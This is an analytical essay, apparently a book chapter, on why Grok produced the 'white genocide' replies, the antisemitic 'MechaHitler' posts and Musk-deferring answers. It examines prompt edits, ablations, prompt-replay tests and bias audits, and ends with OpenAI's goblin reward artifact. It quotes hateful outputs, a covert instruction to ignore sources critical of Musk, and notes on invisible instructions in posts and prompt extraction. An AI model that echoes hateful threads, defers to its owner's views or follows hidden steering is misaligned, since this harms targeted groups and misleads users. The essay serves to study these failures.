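xAI explained itself late the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it wrote, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This person had got around the company's review process. xAI did not identify them or publish the text they had added. It promised to post Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

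The company had given a similar explanation in February. When users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, its displayed reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said Musk was not involved and an employee had made the change thinking it would help. Babuschkin also blamed the employee's background at OpenAI. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

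Grok's accounts of the May episode were less consistent than those of the February one. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote "white genocide", but in several other replies it claimed it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real. It also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the new text of its prompt. Chatbots often make up such accounts. We know the February instruction was genuine because Babuschkin confirmed it.

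### Why the May pattern points to an instruction

A disposition learned in training should usually show up more on related subjects than on distant ones. A model trained in a way that made it focus on South Africa, for example, might mention the country when someone asked about farming, crime or refugees. But Grok mentioned it in replies to posts about baseball scores and cartoons. A line in the system prompt can cause this, because the model receives it with every question, whether or not it is relevant.

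Grok's posts about South Africa also suggest that it was following an instruction to raise the subject and had kept much of its earlier view of it. In a reply about a pitcher's pay, it called the claim of white genocide "highly debated", then added that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined" and that farm attacks were part of general crime. A model trained to believe the claim would presumably have argued for it.

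The sudden start and end also fit a prompt edit, but they are weaker evidence because a company can replace a model's weights quickly too. OpenAI did so when it put HH into service and withdrew it within days. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes another way to give a chatbot a fixed topic. In 2024, Anthropic amplified the internal activity that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. This method takes far more work than typing a sentence into a prompt. The answers also differed, since Golden Gate Claude worked the bridge into the task, while Grok ignored the question or added a separate speech at the end.

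xAI admitted to the bad instruction in Grok's prompt. Because the admission embarrassed the company and matched what outsiders had seen, a prompt change is the best-supported cause of any episode described so far. A fault that put the same posts about South Africa into every search result could have looked much the same. xAI has not released the log of prompt changes, which would show who made the edit and what it said.

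### Answers that outlasted an edit

Some of what Grok wrote in May fits the prompt explanation less well. On 15 May, a day after the off-topic replies, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust because "mainstream sources" might have manipulated it for political ends. It later attributed the statement to a programming error. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the unauthorised edit had told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general, and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust.

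The ordinary prompt could have done the same. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the instructions xAI published for the reply bot that month included "You are extremely skeptical". They also told the bot not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. If those lines were already in use on 15 May, they could have led Grok to doubt a well-documented fact without a rogue employee's change. By 21 May, Grok was again relying on mainstream academic sources about the Holocaust.

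In February, xAI removed the instruction protecting Musk and Trump, but Grok's answers about them remained softer than before. In tests in April, it no longer called the two major sources of disinformation, as it had earlier, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder took this as a sign that the company might also be using other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about those controls.

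Changed weights would explain why a change in Grok's answers persisted after a return to the old prompt. New web content could also explain it, because a model that searches before answering would by then have found many articles about the February affair. A few repeated questions can't separate these causes, but they do show that knowing the prompt is not enough to explain Grok's answers.

### From Musk's announcement to the apology

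In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Their suggestions included the false claim that second-hand smoke does not exist. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", without saying how.

xAI added several lines to Grok's public prompt on Sunday evening, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* in The Verge. They included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if those claims were well substantiated.

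xAI said it made another change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when it updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model does. The update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, which the company had retired but not deleted.

On Tuesday, Grok's posts became openly antisemitic. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who drowned in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme leftist activism and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Asked why Hitler would be effective, it described round-ups and camps with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic sexual threats against a user.

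The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern on Tuesday. Around that time, Grok posted that it condemned Nazism and that the earlier posts were an error "from an earlier model iteration". xAI stopped the bot's text replies, and for a while Grok answered only with images. The company also removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On Wednesday it replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, as already planned. The apology appeared on the night of 11–12 July.

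### How old instructions could produce new hatred

xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, which means taking out parts of the instructions and checking how the replies change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three passages they blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last told it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

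According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its "core values" and to follow the earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful. Suppose someone writes a bigoted post and tags the bot. The instruction about tone favours a reply in the same spirit, and because the bot should not repeat the post, it may well add new bigotry. Its reply becomes part of the thread, so the next answer has two hateful posts to match. The persona selection model predicts the same escalation.

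The prompt lines xAI blamed do look mild, but they could make Grok sound like a Nazi without describing one, because they instructed it to match its surroundings, and on X those sometimes included Nazis. This mechanism answers a common objection to xAI's account, made by maxread in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's whole personality.

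The mechanism also fits how Grok's answers varied with the audience. *No, Grok, No*, by thezvi, collects posts from those days, including an exchange in which Grok told a Jewish user that it opposed "genocidal" solutions. According to all the reports thezvi had seen, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public bot was praising Hitler. If both versions ran on the same weights, that is strong evidence that the public bot's instructions or input triggered the posts, though xAI has not confirmed this.

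An archive of Grok's posts shows mirroring on a smaller scale. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered nearly 1.1 million posts from conversations with the bot between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, as toxic. Three people read all 366 and found that Grok was rarely toxic without encouragement. Some users had asked it to play a character, such as Snoop Dogg translating a politician's condolences with added swearing. Others swore at Grok, and it swore back. In one such reply, it also correctly explained why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water.

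At least some of these examples come from outside the 16 hours, so Grok had some tendency to mirror users before the July update. But the word "deprecated" implies that the lines about tone had been used before. If Grok was already instructed to match users in March, the early examples show the effect of an instruction rather than a tendency in the model's weights.

The archive is of little help in studying the July outburst. The classifier found no threats or attacks on anyone's identity, although Grok had publicly posted both that month. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them, and for part of the summer they sampled conversations at about half the usual rate. Their figure of 0.09 per cent is a lower limit on how often Grok was toxic over seven months, and can't be used to estimate the rate on 8 July.

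### A trigger in the prompt, a readiness in the weights

xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the language model has two possible meanings. It may mean only that the update did not alter the weights, which is plausible. Or it may mean that the weights did not matter, and that any model given those instructions would have done the same. xAI's ablations can't support that stronger claim, because they varied the instructions and held the model constant.

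As an invented example, suppose the old prompt lines raise the share of extremist replies from 0.01 to 1 per cent in Grok 3, but only from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent in another company's model. Engineers at xAI would be right to conclude that the lines had caused the outburst, since removing them would end it. Someone who compared the two models under the same lines would also be right to conclude that Grok's weights had made it fifty times as likely to give extremist replies. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, most of the effect would be an interaction between weights and prompt.

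Any large model has some readiness to adopt an extremist character, because the characters it learns in pre-training include internet bigots. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that Grok's posts did not surprise him, given the unfiltered online data that such models first learn from. In July, three fairly ordinary sentences about tone and candour seem to have been enough to overcome whatever resistance to such characters Grok's post-training had left.

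There is reason to suspect that xAI's training left Grok less resistant to giving offensive replies than its competitors' models. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI told the people who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Such ratings could weaken a model's tendency to avoid offensive replies even if no rater ever approved of an antisemitic one. thezvi quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, who thought it was very hard to move a model trained on human feedback even to the political centre, and that xAI must have pushed Grok hard. Others wondered whether xAI had trained the model on the "divisive facts" users had sent to Musk, and whether this had made its behaviour worse more generally. The idea is reasonable, because narrow training has changed models broadly in laboratory experiments, but nobody outside xAI knows whether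 the company used those posts.

After the outburst, CNN ran the nearest thing to a public test of how readily Grok would produce antisemitic content. Its correspondent asked Grok 4 to adopt a white nationalist tone and then asked whether people should be careful around Jews. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* describes the reply, a stream of conspiracy theories about Jewish control of banks and television. CNN got similar results several times over several days, but by the Sunday the same request no longer worked. Such a quick change suggests that xAI had added a new instruction or filter. The test shows that a single request from a user could bring out an antisemitic character in Grok 4, but it is weaker evidence about Grok 3, which had different weights.

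The most informative test would give several companies' models the three passages xAI blamed, along with the same hateful threads. Nobody appears to have published such a test. thezvi was "very confident" that adding the public "politically incorrect" line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. This is probably right about that line, but it is an untested prediction made before xAI had identified the other three passages. Outsiders could still run the test because the passages are public, though they would have to reconstruct the rest of the prompt and the deleted threads.

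A readiness also falls short of a value in the sense used here. During the same week, Grok blamed Trump's cuts to the weather service for deaths in the Texas floods, which a model with a settled far-right outlook would not have done. thezvi concluded that xAI had not made Grok produce Nazi propaganda in every context. If the weights held any broad disposition, it was probably a willingness to adopt the views of whoever was talking, which would have been consistent across topics, unlike the antisemitism.

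### Replies from before the update

Grok posted some antisemitic replies more than a day before the old instructions came back, too early for xAI's explanation to cover them. Between Musk's announcement on Friday and the prompt change on Sunday evening, a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films. Grok answered "Yes", named Jewish executives, and said critics believed the number of such executives influenced the content. When asked why the group did this, Grok offered theories. These posts were milder than Tuesday's because Grok attributed much of the argument to critics, but they still repeated an old antisemitic stereotype.

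Ha (2025) notes in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* that Musk had earlier promised to retrain Grok because its training data contained "far too much garbage". If the improvement he announced on 4 July involved new weights, training may have contributed to the weekend's replies and left the model more prone to Tuesday's extremist posts. Alternatively, xAI may have changed the prompt before publishing the change, or made other prompt changes that it never published.

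The search system is another possible cause. One observer quoted by thezvi noticed that a recent edit had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web results. Without those lines, Grok might repeat confidently stated bigotry as if it came from an authority. Grok also wrote in the first person, as if it were Musk, about meeting the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and nobody has explained how that relates to the rest of its behavior.

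xAI's apology covers only 16 hours, so it does not explain the whole week. The company has not said what changed on 4 July, although that change is the part of the episode most likely to have involved new weights.

### Whether the "politically incorrect" line was enough

Many early reports blamed the "politically incorrect" line for the July posts. xAI did not, but it blamed three other passages, including a similar one about not being afraid to offend. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that this similar passage appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI had promised after May to be open about its prompts, yet text it blamed for the July posts was missing from the public files. Willison attributed part of the problem to xAI updating those files by hand.

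If xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line, Grok's behavior afterwards would be a rough test of whether the line was sufficient to produce the extremist posts. Reports from mid-July conflict on whether xAI did so. Field, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, wrote on 15 July that xAI had briefly removed the line and put it back "in recent days". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found it in the prompt, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the company removed it at that point.

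The most likely explanation is that xAI kept several prompts and the reporters read different ones. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* distinguishes Grok 3, whose prompt had lost the permission after the antisemitic posts, from Grok 4, whose prompt contained it. A copy of Grok 4's instructions posted by a third party, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), includes the permission with a new condition that claims rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The permission was therefore probably in Grok 4's prompt before 15 July, and reporters may have described it as returning partly because a new model had arrived with its own prompt.

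Putting the stages side by side gives some idea of what the line could do alone.

| Stage in July 2025 | Model | "Politically incorrect" line | The three old passages | Antisemitic posts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 July to Sunday evening | Grok 3, perhaps retrained | Not in the public prompt | Inactive, according to xAI | Stereotypes about Jewish film executives |
| The next 31 hours | Grok 3 | In the public prompt | Inactive, according to xAI | No praise of Hitler |
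| The 16 hours of the update | Grok 3 | In the public prompt | Active | Praise of Hitler, "MechaHitler" |
| Mid-July | Grok 4 | In the prompt, by most accounts | Removed | "Hitler" given as a surname; CNN's requested replies |

The second and third stages are the best to compare, because the model was probably the same in both. Grok seems to have had the line for 31 hours without praising Hitler, and started praising him only after the old passages returned. This supports xAI's claim that those passages mattered, and suggests that the line was not enough on its own. The line may still have been necessary, since nobody outside the company has seen how Grok behaves with the old passages but without the line. The comparison is also weakened by the short time involved, and by the fact that many more people would have tried to provoke shocking replies once the first ones had spread.

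Mid-July is a weaker test of the line's effect. No outburst of similar size was reported after Grok 4 was released with the line in its prompt, but the weights were new, and xAI had added other instructions around the line, including one to treat posts by X users as biased. xAI had also announced a filter to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. Any of these changes might have prevented a recurrence even if the line was dangerous on its own.

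The "Hitler" surname had a different cause, according to xAI. Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Willison (2025) traced this instruction to a change in a prompt file specific to Grok 4. If xAI's explanation is right, search results about Grok shaped its behaviour, as von Hagen's tweet had shaped Bing's. The July posts could therefore influence a later model even if it isn't trained on them.

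### Musk's charge of compliance

On 9 July, before the company had explained anything, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Much of the record fits his account. Users were competing to get outrageous answers out of the bot, and the question about a 20th-century figure invited the answer Hitler. The name "MechaHitler" seems to have come up when someone asked Grok to choose between it and a crude Jewish-themed name. thezvi also warns that posts to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks spontaneous in a screenshot may have been following them.

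But compliance doesn't explain everything. The Decoder's *Grok praised Hitler and spread anti-Semitic memes following a recent update* says some of the posts appeared in threads without clear prompting from a user, and Engadget reports Nazi references that nobody had asked for. Hidden instructions may account for a few of these. The person who asked about remarks like Cindy Steinberg's may not have wanted a theory about surnames. When given a choice between two names, Grok could have picked the other one or declined. thezvi thought no other language model would have fallen for it.

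Musk's remark that Grok was too eager to please also suggests a different cause from the one xAI gave in its apology three days later. Being too eager to please is usually a trait of a model, like the sycophancy of GPT-4o, and would naturally be fixed with more training. xAI blamed a few sentences that told Grok to be engaging, which could be fixed by deleting them. Both explanations can be true if the sentences strengthened an eagerness that the weights already had. In that case the language model was part of the cause, and xAI's description of the update as independent of the model is correct only in the sense that the update didn't change the weights.

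### What xAI could still show

The public record shows that Grok wrote the July posts, that its published instructions had changed two days earlier, and that the worst posts stopped around the time xAI says it withdrew the update. Only xAI's own account supports the claims about the three passages and their effect. The company has a commercial interest in blaming old code rather than a model it was about to replace, but its account fits the timing and explains the private version's good behaviour better than a change to the model's weights would.

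xAI could settle much of the rest by publishing the ablation results, with the number of threads tested and the rate of extremist replies under each version of the instructions. Those rates would show whether one passage did most of the work or whether all three had to be present together with the public line. Running the July instructions on the Grok 3 weights from before and after 4 July would show whether the announced improvement had made the model easier to trigger. If there was only one set of weights throughout, xAI could say so in a sentence.

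xAI also has the logs of what the bot had read before each reply, including deleted posts and hidden text, which would make it possible to separate users' provocations from Grok's own contributions. For the spring, the equivalent records are the text of the May edit and the details of any training Grok received between February and April. xAI improved on Microsoft's disclosures about Bing by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, but it left out the weights, the filters and, in July, the instructions it blamed for the posts.

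## Grok's political answers under different system prompts

xAI tested its July instructions by removing them piece by piece, but it did not publish the results. In September 2025 the *New York Times* ran a similar test from outside, using ordinary political questions. xAI had posted many of Grok's old system prompts and sells access to the model, so reporters could put an old prompt back in front of it and see what changed. This is the nearest thing to a prompt swap in any of the public cases. Nobody outside Microsoft could do it with Bing, and OpenAI has not published the comparison its logs of GPT-4o would allow.

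### The replayed prompts

The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, they sent the questions to Grok through its API with the system prompts xAI had used on various dates. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports thousands of responses, so they presumably asked each question many times.

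One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, which allowed "politically incorrect" claims, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between those dates, Musk criticized the public bot for saying that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support.

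By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the *Times* article that FlowingData quotes. With 41 questions, that means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. That count alone is weak evidence of a push to the right, because if 35 answers had each been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would have moved right about one time in six, though chance is a less likely explanation for the split by subject.

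The timing is also consistent with a prompt effect, which should come and go with the instructions. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, an update moved Grok's answers significantly to the left after the antisemitic posts of early July, and xAI reversed the shift days later. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, with a new instruction not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

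The *Times* also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If xAI had trained the public bot's whole slant into the weights, Unprompted Grok should have shown it too. The Decoder concludes that the slant came from deliberate editorial choices, which is reasonable if both products used the same weights.

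But "neutral" is a loose description, because rival chatbots differ. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that in a 2026 *Washington Post* test, the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on 80 per cent of questions, while Gemini presented both sides on 93 per cent. The *Times* result shows that Grok without its prompt resembled its competitors, which may have leaned one way.

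### Why some answers moved left

The *Times* took the leftward answers as a sign of how hard it might be for Musk to alter Grok. The Decoder describes Grok as still leaning left on social topics, whereas the passage FlowingData quotes says that its answers on those topics had moved further left. An answer that stays the same under a new prompt suggests a disposition in the weights that the prompt did not overwrite. If the answer instead moves against the prompt's apparent purpose, the prompt did have an effect, but not the one xAI seems to have wanted.

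The new instructions may have affected how readily Grok took a position as well as which position it took. In May it avoided the question about violence. The July prompts encouraged it to think more independently and to make unpopular claims if it could substantiate them. If the weights already favoured liberal answers on abortion but Grok usually hedged, an instruction to stop hedging would make it give those answers more plainly without changing its political leaning.

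Musk has offered a reason why the weights might lean that way. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained of "woke" answers, Musk replied that Grok had been trained on the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. The July prompts told Grok to distrust the media and be blunt. On this account, they did not supply a conservative outlook, and Grok's answers depended on how those instructions interacted with what it had learned about each subject in training.

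The transcripts could test this explanation. It holds up if Grok mostly hedged on abortion in May and gave openly liberal answers in July, but if Grok gave conservative answers in May, something else caused the change. Either way, a general instruction to be politically incorrect tests a disposition less severely than an explicit order to argue against abortion.

### How closely the test matched the bot on X

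The accounts in The Decoder, heise and FlowingData don't identify the model that the *Times* tested. This matters because Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July. If the reporters used one model for every prompt, the comparison isolates the effect of the prompts, but it may include combinations of prompt and model that never ran on X. If they tested each prompt on the model it was used with at the time, the answers are closer to what the public saw, but the change of model could explain part of the shift.

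Those accounts also don't explain how the *Times* scored an answer as left or right. The style of the questions can affect such scores. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared questions built from fixed templates with more varied ones written by a language model. On neutrally worded questions, Grok's answers to the templated versions were further from neutral in 15 of 18 settings. The *Times* kept its questions the same, so their style alone can't have produced the change from May to July. But the effect of style means that Grok may take a different position in a survey than in ordinary conversation.

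Exchanges with Grok on X are particularly unlike a survey. Migliarini and colleagues found that people often bring Grok into political arguments as a referee, as when one user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent. Grok's instructions may also have differed, since Willison found that xAI's published prompts for the week of the July outburst were incomplete.

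### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinion

The *Times* also described a change that began when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. An instruction to distrust the media could have removed the old answer but doesn't explain the new one, so xAI may have added something more specific. However, Grok 4 soon arrived at Musk's opinions without any visible instruction to do so.

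Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the new model to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In its displayed reasoning, Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions. It then searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes another user's trace, in which Grok wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily describes Grok's response to a question about New York's mayoral election. Grok found that Musk's latest posts didn't mention the race, then wrote that Zohran Mamdani's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision".

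The Decoder reports that Grok ran similar searches for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango. Most questions in AFP's tests did not prompt these searches either.

The visible system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. For controversial subjects, it called for sources representing all sides. Willison also got Grok to print the instructions for its search tool, which did not mention Musk. A hidden instruction remained possible, but Willison doubted xAI was concealing one because Grok repeated its prompt so readily. He guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked up Musk's views when it had to give an opinion.

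On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. Because the model identified itself as Grok 4 by xAI, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show how it reached an answer, but here the searches support the explanation.

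When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments, although he had asked for a one-word answer. On this account, the wording mattered because the revised question did not ask for Grok's own view, so Grok had no need to find one.

Another user's run is also evidence against the idea that Grok was simply loyal to Musk. In that run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements about the conflict and answered "Palestine". In both runs, Grok was asked for its opinion and looked for an outside authority on what it thinks. The answers conflicted, and whether Grok sounded like Musk depended on which authority it found.

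The persona selection model helps explain how a bare statement of identity can have this effect. A line such as "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" contains no political instruction, but it specifies which character the model should write. The model has learned a lot about xAI, so it can infer how a character made by xAI might behave. A different name or maker could lead to different inferences. Researchers could test this by changing only the company in that line and keeping Grok's weights the same. If Grok then looked up the other company's owner, the behaviour would be general deference to whoever made it. If it still looked up Musk, training had probably tied the behaviour to him specifically.

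Grok 4 Heavy gave itself the surname "Hitler" for the same reason. In both cases, Grok searched the internet for the answer to a question about itself and found one that other people had supplied.

### What the prompt fix left in place

xAI dealt with both faults by editing prompts. One new line told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The instruction not to trust outside sources about its identity, which Willison (2025) quotes, also told it to "represent the identity you already know".

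These lines did not alter the weights that had led Grok to search for Musk's views. Grok could do so again if xAI deleted the lines or if a developer used the same weights with a different prompt. xAI seems to have recognised this. On 13 July, the prompt included a note that taking preferences from its developers' public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The same promise was still in Grok's public prompt that November, when CryptoRank quoted it.

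That month, the public bot began praising Musk extravagantly. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, in The Verge, lists Grok's claims that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld. VentureBeat reports that when people asked the same question about Bill Gates or someone else, Grok was often far more critical. This difference makes it unlikely that the praise was only a response to a silly question. But it doesn't show whether the favouritism came from the weights or from the instructions on X, so it doesn't prove that the July disposition had survived.

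Grok's tendency to search for Musk's views was, as far as anyone can tell, in its weights, but it fits poorly with the sense of "value" used here. Grok ran these searches on some contested questions, didn't run them when the question was reworded from "you" to "one", and sometimes arrived at an opinion other than Musk's.

### Later versions of Grok

The *Times* varied the prompt, while *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used the same script with two releases, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 that July. A simulated user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about abortion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The study ran 50 conversations for each identity. GPT-5.5 scored Grok's positions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 was most opposed to abortion.

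Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed it a second time. When it did, its answers roughly matched the user's own views, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 answered more readily and no longer accommodated liberals. Its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on the turn. Strong conservatives still got answers close to their own view, at 0.8. Moderate conservatives got answers at 3.6, so Grok 4.3 accommodated them less than Grok 3 had.

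An ordinary bias score would have missed most of this, since the two releases averaged 5.10 and 4.72 with refusals counted as 5, the midpoint. There could be similar differences behind the *Times* figures, because we can't tell whom a chatbot is trying to please from questions asked without any information about the user.

Grok 4.3 also accommodated users on subjects other than abortion. Its answers on gun control followed the identity the user had revealed when discussing abortion. None of the five other systems in the study did this. On climate change, it stated the evidence less strongly to sceptics than to a user with no stated view. But it condemned Nazism to every user, including those who expressed sympathy for it. A disposition to side with conservative users that carries over to a new subject is a better candidate for a value than Grok 4's searches, though the Nazism result shows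 that it has limits.

Timoneda cannot say why the releases differ. xAI has advertised a political aim for Grok, and a spokesperson told Fox News that an intermediate version, Grok 4.20, was "the only non-woke AI in existence". But a new release can change both the instructions and the weights, and researchers cannot separate the two effects by running Grok 3 under the newer version's prompt, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

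Other studies from 2026 suggest that Grok had moved right on some social questions where the 2025 prompts had not shifted it that way. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments 40 per cent of the time and only right-leaning ones 33 per cent of the time in the *Washington Post* test, but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, scored models from −2 to +2 on political proposals. Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged +0.83. Neither result is a before-and-after comparison, and Grok had already given a conservative answer about gender under the prompt of 11 July 2025.

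A test before the 2026 midterm elections shows that Grok's political answers can depend heavily on internet search, not just the prompt. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked models through their APIs to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. Parikh then reran 30 races with internet search disabled. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that Grok made no choice in 27 of them and picked Democrats in the other three. GPT still chose Democrats in 24.

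Parikh concluded that GPT's preference probably came from the model itself, and Grok's largely from its searches and sources. That leaves open why Grok chose those searches. It looked up candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy more often, while GPT favoured healthcare and abortion, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok's weights may favour those subjects, or an instruction may steer it towards them. Every API request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (words or fragments of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If those tokens contain political instructions, a test with a blank system prompt doesn't show how Grok's weights behave without instructions.

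## Goblins in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

The best-documented reward artifact in a deployed chatbot is harmless. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly compared things to goblins and gremlins in answers unrelated to folklore. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to one reward signal and gives measurements for each step of the investigation.

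### From the word to the reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, though it may have begun earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

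These counts rule out a false impression created by a few memorable screenshots, which was hard to do with Bing. They don't identify a cause, because a launch can bring new weights and new prompts at the same time, and words also come into fashion. OpenAI was not especially alarmed. It did not publish the underlying rate, and a very rare word can triple in frequency and still be rare.

A few months later, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where the mentions came from. One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", was set by a system prompt that described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

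OpenAI took this clustering as evidence against an internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, andreea calls that argument reasonable but not enough, since internet culture supplies the vocabulary. That seems right, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen words that a model already sometimes writes, and the model must have learned somewhere that a messy object can be called a goblin. But a fashion doesn't explain why the word clustered in one setting.

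The prompt for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality might explain the goblins. The parts OpenAI published don't mention them, but they ask for playful language. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

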